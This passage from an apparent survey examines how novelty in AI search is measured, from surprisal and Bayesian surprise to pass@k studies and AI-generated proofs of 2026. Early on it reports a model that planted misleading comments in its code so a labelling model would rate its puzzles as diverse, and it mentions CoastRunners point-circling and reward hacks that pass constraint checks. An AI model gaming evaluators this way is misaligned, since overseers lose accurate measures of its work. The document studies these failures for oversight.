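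Dharna and colleagues describe a test that began with only three puzzles in the archive. The first model began adding comments at the top of its code that listed skills the puzzle supposedly needed, such as tree traversal or string manipulation. The code itself was often simple and unrelated to those skills. The labelling model assigned labels that matched the comments, so most of the cells filled up and the archive appeared very diverse. Pourcel's team solved the problem by showing the labelling model only the code, without the comments.

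Whidden's agent at least had to find screens that differed, but here the puzzle writer controlled the text that the descriptors came from, so a puzzle could earn a label without differing in the way the label described. Newer systems may be open to the same failure. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which searches for varied recommendations, a language model compares each new entry with its nearest neighbours and classifies it as novel or not. Each entry includes text that the system generated. An entry classified as novel goes into the archive without any comparison of quality, so a misclassification could let in a poor one.

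### Improbability

Another family of measures uses probability instead of distance. The *surprisal* of an event is

S = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that a reference model gives the event. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* calls this the oldest and probably the best justified way to quantify how predictable something is. The unit is the bit, and each extra bit means that the event is half as likely. For an agent, the reference is usually a policy, such as that of human players or of an earlier version of the agent. Under the 1 in 10,000 estimate for human players, AlphaGo's move 37 carries 13.3 bits, while under KataGo's 25 per cent it carries 2.

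Surprisal can be calculated without behaviour descriptors, but it requires a policy that assigns a probability to every action an agent might take. These probabilities are hardest to estimate for rare actions, which are the ones surprisal is meant to identify. Nobody has records of humans playing tens of thousands of positions just like the one before move 37, so a figure such as 1 in 10,000 has to come from a model that generalises from other positions.

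The surprisals of independent steps add up, so a long run of ordinary steps can look remarkable, as it did under the trajectory mapping. Dividing the total by the number of steps corrects for length, but then one extraordinary step among thousands barely changes the average.

Surprisal also gives high scores to random behaviour. Suppose a Go program picks evenly among 325 empty points. Its average surprisal is at least log₂ 325, or about 8.3 bits a move, and it is that low only if the reference policy also treats all 325 points as equally likely. If the reference policy gives a typical professional's move a probability of one quarter, the professional averages about 2 bits. Surprisal would therefore rank the random program as far more inventive than the professional.

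### Change of belief

People usually find random moves tedious rather than surprising, which suggests that improbability is not quite what they mean by surprise. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, describe a measure by Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi called *Bayesian surprise*, which is the amount by which an observation changes an observer's beliefs. The observer starts with several hypotheses M, each with a probability P(M), and uses Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities after seeing new data D. Bayesian surprise is the divergence between the new beliefs and the old:

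BS = sum over all M of P(M | D) × log₂ [P(M | D) / P(M)]

Itti and Baldi call the unit a "wow". For a single hypothesis, one wow corresponds to a doubling of its probability.

Suppose an overseer is testing a new agent on CoastRunners. The overseer is 90 per cent sure that it has learned to race and gives a 10 per cent chance to the possibility that it circles for points. A short clip shows the boat turning back towards some targets. A racing boat would produce such a clip 1 per cent of the time and a circling boat 80 per cent of the time. The total probability of the clip is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.089. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the boat is circling rises to 0.08 / 0.089, or about 90 per cent. The Bayesian surprise is

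0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 2.5 bits

The surprisal of the same clip is −log₂ 0.089, or 3.5 bits. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* explains that surprisal is the sum of the Bayesian surprise and a second term for how improbable the observation still is under the updated beliefs. Here the second term is about 1 bit, which accounts for the difference. A second clip like the first adds only 0.14 bits of Bayesian surprise, because the overseer already thinks the boat is circling.

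Bayesian surprise handles noise well. Suppose the next clip is static, which either kind of boat would produce once in a million times. Its surprisal is about 20 bits, but its Bayesian surprise is zero because it is equally likely under both hypotheses. Barto and colleagues note that Jürgen Schmidhuber's group had earlier used the same quantity as a curiosity reward, which steers an agent away from places where it has nothing to learn.

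The weakness of Bayesian surprise is that the observer has to list the hypotheses in advance. If all of Krenn's hypotheses had ruled out a tenth dimension of entanglement, each would have given Melvin's result a probability of zero, and updating them with Bayes' theorem would have meant dividing by zero. The measure is therefore undefined for a result that overturns every hypothesis on the list. Adding a hypothesis such as "something I have not thought of" doesn't help much, because nobody can say how probable it makes any particular observation.

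### Prediction error

Instead of listing hypotheses, researchers can train a model to predict solutions and measure how wrong it is about a new one:

error = (observed value − predicted value)²

*Towards Game-based Metrics for Computational Co-Creativity* (Canaan, Menzel and colleagues, 2018) shows how far a model's prediction error can differ from distance as a measure of novelty. If the known points are (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), a new point at (10, 100) is about 91 units from its nearest neighbour, so a distance measure rates it as very novel. But a model that has fitted the curve y = x² to the known points predicts the new one with zero error. Conversely, a point at (2.5, 9) is only half a unit from (3, 9), but the model predicts a height of 6.25 there and is off by 2.75.

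Canaan and colleagues add that the two approaches are not sharply separate, because a distance score is in effect a very simple model in which distant points are improbable. The choice still matters for an overseer, because if engineers understand the principle behind a family of designs, an extreme design that follows the principle may be less worrying than a slightly different one that breaks it.

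Prediction error alone has the same trouble with noise as surprisal, since nobody can predict static. Ren (2026), in *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable*, tries to solve this by letting the model study each new item briefly. L₀ is the model's error when it first meets the item and L_T is its error after a few steps of learning, so

learning progress = L₀ − L_T

Ren used a model that had learned to reconstruct handwritten digits. Korean and Greek characters were unfamiliar to it but easy to learn, while noise stayed unfamiliar. However, very noisy images scored too high on progress, because their initial error was so large that even a small proportional improvement was a large absolute one. Ren therefore multiplied progress by two factors, one favouring items whose initial error is near a chosen target and the other favouring items with a low final error. The combined score ranked Korean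 and Greek characters above partly noisy digits with the same initial error, and was almost zero for pure noise.

Those two factors limit how far from the familiar an item can be and still score well. An item that the model cannot learn in a few steps scores much like noise. Krenn needed several days of discussion with Zeilinger to understand the ten-dimensional state. A measure that gave him only a few minutes to learn might have rated the state worthless.

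### Ratings by people

Experts can also rate novelty directly, usually on a numerical scale, and the score is the average of their ratings:

r̄ = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Experts have an advantage over a fixed set of descriptors because they can respond to a feature that nobody listed beforehand, as the physicists in Lausanne did when they objected to the strain on the tokamak. But the average of the experts' judgments is informative only if they more or less agree.

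Raw agreement can be misleading when most solutions are ordinary. Suppose two experts each look at 100 solutions and call ten of them new. They give the same verdict on 86, which sounds like strong agreement. But two people who picked ten solutions at random would agree on about 82, because most of their verdicts would be "not new". A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

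Each expert called ten solutions new, but only three of these were the same. Their agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

How well experts agree probably depends on what they are rating. The Go players who saw move 37 agreed that it was strange, but Hassabis and KataGo's developer have given quite different accounts of how much it helped AlphaGo. One case can't show how often experts agree in general, so an overseer who relies on a panel has to measure how well its members agree on the task at hand.

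### Novelty scores and value

A high novelty score is not evidence of value, and random noise is the clearest example. Canaan and colleagues imagine a "poem generator" that prints long strings of random characters. Its output would score as novel on both distance and prediction error, but nobody would call it poetry.

| Measure | What it needs | How random noise scores |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to k nearest neighbours | Descriptors, a scale for each, an archive | High if the descriptors pick it up |
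| Grid of cells | A few descriptors divided into intervals | New if it lands in an empty cell |
| Surprisal | A reference policy with probabilities | High |
| Bayesian surprise | A list of hypotheses with probabilities | Zero if it favours none of them |
| Prediction error | A trained model | High |
| Learning progress | A model that can go on learning | Low once corrected |
| Expert ratings | Experts who know the earlier solutions | Depends on what they are asked to rate |

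The measures that give noise a low score do not measure value either. In the CoastRunners example, the overseer's 2.5 bits of Bayesian surprise came from bad news. The same probabilities would have produced the same 2.5 bits if the 10 per cent hypothesis had been that the boat had found a faster racing line.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, a set of engineering and scientific problems for testing how inventive agents are, deal with this by scoring novelty and performance separately. A solution s gets

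N(s) = C(s) × (distance from s to the nearest known solution)

where C(s) is 1 if the solution runs and satisfies the constraints of the task and 0 if it does not. Random code would almost always fail that check and score zero. A reward hack that broke no written constraint would pass it, and could do well on both novelty and performance.

The distance in this formula also depends on how complete the collection of known solutions is. Adding a solution can reduce the distance to the nearest neighbour but never increase it, so a gap in the collection can only make new work look more novel than it is. Melvin's technique would have seemed far from anything known until someone added the 1991 experiment.

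Novelty may also be a poor guide to which searches succeed. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran evolutionary searches with 15 language models on eight tasks, including route planning and equation discovery, and analysed about 72,000 candidate solutions. They defined a candidate's novelty as its distance from the nearest earlier candidate. Models that produced more novel candidates did not end up with better results. Novelty made an improvement more likely only when the search stayed close to solutions that were already good.

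That seems to conflict with the maze result, where novelty search did far better than a search for the goal. The tasks may explain the difference. Lehman and Stanley chose a maze in which higher scores led into dead ends, so ignoring the score was an advantage. The language models had only 30 rounds of ten candidates each, on tasks where small improvements tended to add up. So novelty is more useful to a search when the score is more misleading, and an overseer may not know in advance how misleading it is.

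### Novelty that the chosen features cannot show

The measures in the table all depend on someone's choice of what to record, which limits the kinds of novelty they can detect. Suppose a chemist before Kekulé had measured the novelty of carbon compounds by two descriptors, the number of carbon atoms and the number of branches. A six-carbon ring and a straight six-carbon chain both have six carbon atoms and no branches, so the distance between them would be zero, even though the ring was a major discovery in chemistry.

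Novelty measured this way is exploratory in Boden's sense, meaning that a solution occupies an unusual position in a space someone has already described. Transformational novelty may require a new descriptor, such as whether the chain closes on itself, which people think to add only after they have understood the solution. Without it, a measure can miss the change completely, as in the benzene example, or record it as an extreme case of something familiar, as with the robot on its hips.

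*Agent Spaces* (2021) regards the subjectivity of the descriptors as a weakness of novelty search. Lehman and Stanley accept it as part of the method, and their experiments show which descriptors do harm. When they divided the maze into four squares and recorded only the square where the robot finished, novelty search still solved the maze consistently. When they recorded only the robot's distance from the goal, the search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. Each square groups places that are near each other, but distance from the goal groups places on opposite sides of the maze, so a robot that opened up a new route could have the same descriptor as one stuck in a dead end.

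Recording everything about a solution creates another problem, because irrelevant differences then count too. The Pokémon agent's descriptor was the whole screen, including the flowers. Some program searches compare code character by character. The system in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) places each program in a grid according to its performance, its length and its edit distance from other programs, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Renaming every variable would make a program look different by this measure without altering what it does, while replacing a plus sign with a minus sign would barely affect the distance but could change everything the program does.

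*LEVI* (2026) offers some evidence of how much the descriptors matter. It compared three versions of a program search on two scheduling problems. The version with weaker descriptors produced the least varied archive on both problems. A version that started its search differently produced the most varied archives, but they were full of low-scoring programs. The complete system's archives fell between the two in variety and contained many high-scoring programs. However, to measure variety, *LEVI* had to use a language model to convert the programs into lists of numbers, which is another choice of features.

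### Learning the descriptors

Several recent systems try to learn good descriptors instead of having a person choose them. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) warns that descriptors chosen by hand may miss important relationships, and describes an earlier method, AURORA. AURORA trains a neural network to compress the sensor data from the solutions found so far, then uses the compressed data as the descriptors. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) learns both the descriptors and the grid of cells.

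*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) starts from a policy's *occupancy measure*, which records how often the policy leads to each combination of state and action. The method compresses this into a few numbers that preserve the most significant differences in behaviour. On several simulated control tasks, it found diverse policies without hand-chosen descriptors. An occupancy measure is a more principled starting point than a screen image because it describes what the agent does, not just what is visible.

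A language model can also propose the descriptors. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) takes this approach for robots that handle objects. It reports that descriptors that seem relevant are easy to get, but that it is hard to find one on the first try that both drives exploration and produces useful variety. The system therefore tries several from a restricted set.

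These methods reduce the labour of choosing descriptors and may avoid some human blind spots, but those that learn from an archive have a blind spot of their own. *SpecEvo* illustrates it. Part of its description of a program is a long list of numbers, e, that represents the meaning of a short text about the program's strategy. It subtracts the archive's average, ē, and keeps only the eight directions in which the archive varies most. If U holds those directions, the descriptors are

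z = Uᵀ(e − ē)

and the part that the method throws away is

r = (e − ē) − Uz

Suppose the same method described walking robots, and the robots in the archive differed in speed and stride but all kept their hips off the ground. The directions the method kept would then not include hip contact with the ground. The first robot to slide on its hips could have an ordinary z, with everything unusual about it in r. *SpecEvo* refits its descriptors as the archive grows, so later descriptors could capture hip contact if the search had kept enough solutions that varied in it.

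An overseer could monitor the size of r. A large value would suggest that a solution differs in a way the current descriptors do not cover, which is as close as these methods come to detecting a change of space. Noise would also produce large values, so someone would still have to inspect the flagged solutions. And r can include only what the original data recorded. If the data from a tokamak omit the mechanical strain on its structure, descriptors learned from them may not reveal a controller that strains the machine.

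## Testing whether an agent has gone beyond its starting point

A large r doesn't show that a solution has transformational novelty, because plain search can produce one with a large r without changing any rules. Showing transformational novelty requires describing the space the agent started from and explaining why no search inside that space would have reached the solution. Kekulé's ring meets this standard, but few agents start from a space with such clear limits. Researchers have taken the starting point to be a model before reinforcement learning, the problems it trained on, the games people have played, or the methods mathematicians already had.

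### Reinforcement learning and the base model

A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text. Developers often train it further on problems with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This makes models much better at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new solutions or only makes them produce the base model's existing solutions more often.

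A model's average score can't settle this, since a base model that usually fails a problem may still solve it once in fifty attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

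pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems, and reinforcement learning makes the model reliable on problem A but stops it from ever solving problem B.

| Model | Success per attempt on A | Success per attempt on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the base model solves more of the test with 128.

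Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They took four base models, Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama at 8 billion, and compared them with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on mathematics at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems at k = 128. The same reversal occurred in programming and visual reasoning. The researchers concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the base model and cannot exceed its limits. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new reasoning patterns.

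A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by bad reasoning, and this is more likely to happen at least once in 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, which contains school word problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, a difficult competition exam, the base model had sound reasoning for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Lucky guesses therefore don't seem to explain the base models' success, though these samples are small.

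Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They had another language model grade the reasoning, and counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By that standard, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained by reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems up to k = 1,024. A careful human reader probably judges a proof better than the grading model did, but Yue and colleagues could read only a few dozen cases, so neither check is decisive.

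### Longer training and harder starting points

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and used too narrow a range of tasks. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To keep the model from settling too early on a narrow range of outputs, they penalised it for drifting from a reference copy of itself and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one.

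The model's average score on a single attempt rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. Pass@k rose most where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics tasks where it was already strong, pass@k at large k stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues had found, so the two studies conflict less than you would expect from their titles.

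If a starting model never succeeds, every attempt earns a reward of 0 and reinforcement learning has nothing to select. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, got round this on programming tasks by first giving partial credit for each test that a program passed, then switching to all-or-nothing rewards. The model almost never succeeded for a long period, then quickly rose to near-perfect accuracy on some problem families that it had been unable to solve in many attempts. Someone had to decide what deserved partial credit, so the result depended partly on human guidance. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the training problems, can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

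In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) made the starting point easier to control by inventing functions that transform strings of letters. They taught a Llama model each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the output of another. The model learned to handle pairs it had not practised and improved on chains of three or more. In Boden's terms, the new skill is combinational because the model built it from functions it already had.

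*The Invisible Leash* (Wu et al., 2025) compared the correct answers that models could reach before and after training. Training added some, but usually removed more. So reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves within a realistic number of attempts and narrow it at the same time, depending on the tasks and the length of training.

### What pass@k leaves open

One sound solution from the base model shows that the model could reach it, but failure is much weaker evidence that it could not. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Yue and colleagues acknowledge the opposite difficulty: if the number of attempts, k, is astronomically large, even picking words at random would eventually produce the right reasoning. Whether the base model "already had" a solution therefore depends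 on how many attempts one allows, much as whether the robot's right turn lay inside its space depended on α.

This limitation is serious when solutions are long. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, and the base model gets each step right half the time. It completes the proof about once in a million attempts, so it has only a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95 per cent, the model completes the proof on 36 per cent of attempts. Training has only made familiar steps more reliable, but the model now often completes a proof that the base model would almost never have produced. An overseer who relied on tests of the base model would have had no warning of this change.

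Pass@k also measures only whether a model solves a problem, not how. A trained model that found a new method for a problem its base model could already solve would score no higher for it. Similarly, a test of whether a program could win at Go would not have detected what was new in AlphaGo's move 37. The dispute over base models is therefore mainly about which problems a search can solve, and researchers looking for new ways of thinking have to examine the solutions themselves.

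### OMEGA's three kinds of generalisation

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to test directly for different kinds of solution with *OMEGA*, a mathematics benchmark that adapts Boden's typology. Programs generate matched training and test problems in geometry, number theory, algebra, combinatorics, logic and puzzles, so the researchers know what a model has been trained on.

An *exploratory* item requires the model to apply a practised method to a harder case. For example, a model that has learned to count the rectangles formed by the corners of a regular octagon has to do the same for a twelve-sided figure. A *compositional* item requires the model to combine two skills it learned separately, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials and finding a polynomial's roots. In a *transformative* item, the practised method works badly and the model has to replace it. Instead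 of listing every valid case, it may have to count too many cases and subtract the invalid ones. To find how many of the numbers from 000 to 999 contain a 7, one can check all 1,000, or subtract the 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 that have no 7 from 1,000 to get 271.

Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning made clear gains on the benchmark's exploratory items. On logic-grid puzzles, where the starting model scored about 30 per cent, training added 61 percentage points on puzzles like those it had practised and 53 on harder ones. Compositional items improved much less, and transformative items hardly at all. *RL Grokking Recipe*, which has the same lead author as the benchmark paper, applied the three categories to programming a few months later. Its models made solid gains on harder and recombined problems but remained weak on transformative ones.

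These results come from small models trained fairly briefly, so they are poor evidence about the systems of late 2026. But they show that a model can get much better at a method without learning when to abandon it.

The word "transformative" also overstates what the items test. Subtractive counting is in any combinatorics textbook, and a language model has almost certainly encountered it. A model that switches to it may be recalling a method that the training problems did not call for. The test measures whether a model switches from the methods it recently practiced to one the designers already know, so it could not include an item that requires an idea nobody has had.

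### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in the journal PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts in its neural network that people lacked and teach them to some of the best players in the world.

The network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, z. The researchers treated a concept as a direction v in the space of these lists. To find one, they took a position, the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred and a worse continuation that it had considered. They then looked for a direction along which the preferred line always scored at least as high:

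v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ comes from positions in the preferred line and z⁻ from the matching positions in the worse line. Among the directions that met this condition, the researchers chose one that used as few of the network's numbers as possible. Such a direction may capture a plan that unfolds over several moves, without anyone having to name the plan beforehand.

Many directions could satisfy the inequality by chance, so the researchers checked whether each one could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions where the concept applied. They trained this student to copy the stronger version's choices in some of these positions and tested it on others. They kept a concept if the student learned more from its examples than from unrelated ones.

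For novelty, they ran positions from human games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and extracted the main directions in which each collection varied. They then tried to rebuild the concept from each set of directions. With u₁, u₂ and so on as the directions in a set,

error = the smallest possible value of |v − (β₁u₁ + β₂u₂ + …)|²

novelty = error with the human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions

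If v is (0.6, 0.8), the human games give only the direction (1, 0), and AlphaZero's games give only (0, 1), then the error is 0.8² = 0.64 for the human games and 0.6² = 0.36 for AlphaZero's. The novelty score is the difference, 0.28, and the researchers kept concepts with a positive score. The error is the same kind of quantity as r in *SpecEvo*, but here the researchers wanted to find it as evidence of novelty.

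Four grandmasters then solved puzzles that illustrated the surviving concepts, which nobody explained to them in words. They first worked unaided, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

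Three of the players had 12 puzzles in each phase and the fourth had 16. Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 in the first phase to 24 in the last. All four improved, which is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines. Some of the gain could have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last phase. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched the move AlphaZero chose, so the players may partly have learned to predict AlphaZero's choices.

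The novelty test is weaker than the teaching test. Both collections of games passed through AlphaZero's network, so a positive score shows only that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of human play. Human players could have often considered the same idea and rejected it, or used it in games too rarely to affect the main directions. Libratus's huge poker bets would probably have passed a similar test, although experts had seen such bets before.

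Selecting for teachability also makes the strangest concepts harder to find. If the weaker program could not learn an idea from examples, the grandmasters never saw it, even if it was the most foreign idea in the network. Strong players could absorb the remaining concepts in a short session, which makes those concepts useful for teaching but also means they were fairly close to what players already knew.

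### The argument that language models can't transform a space

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) argue in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that agents built on language models can reach combinational and exploratory creativity but not transformational creativity. They distinguish a product's observable qualities from the process that led to it. Their claim about transformational creativity concerns the product and the actions behind it, so it doesn't depend on whether a machine has motives or experience.

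Such an agent chooses its actions by repeatedly predicting what text should come next, which may include a command to use a tool. Because the model learned its predictions from human writing, Franceschelli and Musolesi think its choices follow existing ways of working. Predetermined tools reflect the same ways of working. Some agents can write new tools, but the same model writes them, so on this view the new tools only fill gaps that the developers left.

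Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish three ways of going beyond examples. If the examples are the points 1, 2 and 4 on a line, then 3 is an interpolation and 5 is an extrapolation. A point above the line is a *hyperpolation*, because reaching it requires a dimension that none of the examples has. They hold that transformational creativity needs hyperpolation, and that language models don't do it. They accept that GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics, but class the result as extrapolation because the model found a pattern in simpler cases and generalised it.

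The premise about prediction doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A series of steps can be very unlikely as a whole even if each step is likely, as in the 20-step proof. More importantly, human language can describe ideas that no human has had. Chemists before Kekulé had the words "ring" and "carbon", so a model of their language could have assigned some probability to a sentence that combined them. The model alone would have provided no reason to take that sentence seriously, but a search with a good verifier can provide one.

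Franceschelli and Musolesi also make an exception for models that fine-tuning has pushed away from what they learned from people. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is a form of fine-tuning that rewards correct answers whether or not they resemble human ones. The argument therefore depends partly on what such training adds to a base model, which is still disputed.

Their argument about testing is stronger. One existing method trains a system on examples in n dimensions and tests it in n + 1, as if it had seen only flat shapes and then had to deal with solid ones. Somebody must already have found the extra dimension to write such a test for a real field, and finding it is itself a transformational act. *OMEGA* has the same problem. Franceschelli and Musolesi conclude that a general test may be impossible, and that people may only recognise the purest creativity when agents produce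 something like a new programming paradigm or a new non-Euclidean geometry. Mathematics is a reasonable place to look, because its record is unusually complete and agents have recently added a great deal to it.

### The invariant subspace problem

An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. A rotation of ordinary space, for instance, moves most points but keeps its axis in place. An *invariant subspace* is a part of the space that the operator maps into itself, such as the rotation's axis. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every operator has at least one invariant line. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other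 than zero and the whole space.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that proves the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no by constructing an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Go Check Yourself, in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), replayed the formal proof in three independent checkers and confirmed that the theorem is about Hilbert spaces.

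*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, traces where the idea came from. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators without invariant subspaces on Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces, so a negative answer had a precedent. Many experts still hoped for a positive answer in Hilbert space. Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of one in 2013 but withdrew it after a gap was found, and Enflo himself posted an argument for a positive answer in 2023.

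Claude's operator is the limit of a sequence. Each stage extends a *nilpotent* operator (one that sends every vector to zero if applied enough times) on a finite-dimensional space, and the spaces grow from stage to stage. The proof assumes that the limit has an invariant subspace and derives a contradiction.

While working on the problem, Claude read a construction from a result that OpenAI had published in October. That result concerned the *hyperinvariant* subspaces of an operator T, which are the subspaces that every operator commuting with T maps into themselves. Two operators commute if applying them in either order has the same effect. An operator can lack hyperinvariant subspaces and still have invariant ones, so OpenAI's problem was easier.

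The step from one result to the other can be seen in a line of algebra. OpenAI's construction separated its blocks with projections that commute with the operator. If a projection P commutes with T, then

T(Px) = P(Tx)

so T sends anything in the range of P back into that range, which makes the range an invariant subspace. The separation that worked for the easier problem therefore ruled out a solution to the harder one. Claude instead joined copies of the same block with small perturbations. It obtained the proof on 14 November, nine days after reading OpenAI's construction.

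On this evidence, the counterexample is a new use of known ideas. It extends the earlier construction with one decisive change, since it had to abandon the feature that kept the blocks separate. Within days, the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a self-contained explanation whose title refers to the "coupled-block construction", which suggests that specialists could connect the counterexample to what they knew. But the gap looks much larger if the reference set ends in September 2026, because the construction that Claude adapted was itself the work of an AI. Agents now add to the record that people judge them against, and two modest steps by different agents can add up to a large departure from human mathematics.

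### Spanning trees

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song gave a method that always finds one in time proportional to the size of the network. They wrote that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas, and that they had verified and simplified the work. The model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

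In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes how close researchers had come to a deterministic linear-time algorithm. The best earlier deterministic algorithm took time proportional to n α(n), where α grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network that could exist in practice. An algorithm that makes random choices had already reached linear time. Researchers had tried for decades to do the same without randomness, and Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on the problem.

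The statement by Khanna and colleagues is strong evidence of who had the ideas, but it does not classify them, and neither does Aaronson. The difficulty of the problem doesn't settle the classification either, because by Wiggins's argument about hard exploration, decades of failure are compatible with either a new concept or a very good arrangement of old ones. The result is certainly evidence against the view that such agents can only repeat what people have done, but it can't yet be counted as an example of transformation.

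### Old tricks and a strange code

Aaronson is more specific about another result of the same week, the proof of a conjecture about permanents. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Determinants of large tables are easy to compute, but since the late 1970s mathematicians had conjectured that permanents are hard to compute using only addition, multiplication and constants. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of this conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, on the same day. Aaronson's early impression is that both proofs compress the problem in a highly non-trivial way and then finish with diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Neither uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a newer research programme that Ketan Mulmuley had built to attack a closely related question.

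The best evidence of a new concept is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October 2026. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (messages quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). A code here is a way of writing information redundantly so that errors can be detected by checking a few places. She called it "some alien craziness" and said it was neither of the codes she would have expected, the long code and the short code.

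That was a first reaction on the night of the release, but it came from someone who knew the existing methods very well. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Xie had AI systems read the arguments for 38 of the 372 problem families in OpenAI's release, identify the main devices and search for precedents. The central device in the Unique Games proof was graded "new", meaning that the search found no precedent for it, though its parts might be classical. Other proofs were graded "new combination", and one of the most common patterns was an established method used in an unfamiliar setting. The searches were uneven, so a grade of "new" could reflect a missed paper.

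Whether the new code is transformational depends on the level of description, as with Melvin's optical trick. Researchers had used codes in such proofs for decades, so a strange code is an exploratory find in the space of all codes. But it lies outside the set of codes that specialists considered natural. Aaronson reports that Moshkovitz still thinks a proof with a more natural code may exist. If someone finds one, the strange code will have been a valuable aberration, and nobody will have needed to build a new way of thinking around it. Still, an expert could not place the code, which makes it hard to maintain Franceschelli and Musolesi's claim that a language model cannot generate something that deviates from what exists.

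Their narrower claim still holds for now. Xie found no new foundational theory on the scale of motives or perfectoid spaces, two frameworks that changed how mathematicians approach whole areas. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the release consisted of answers to existing problems, with the questions and the standard of success chosen by people. A proof checker tests whether a proof is correct, not whether its definitions will matter in twenty years. An agent rewarded for settling known conjectures might never develop such a theory even if it could.

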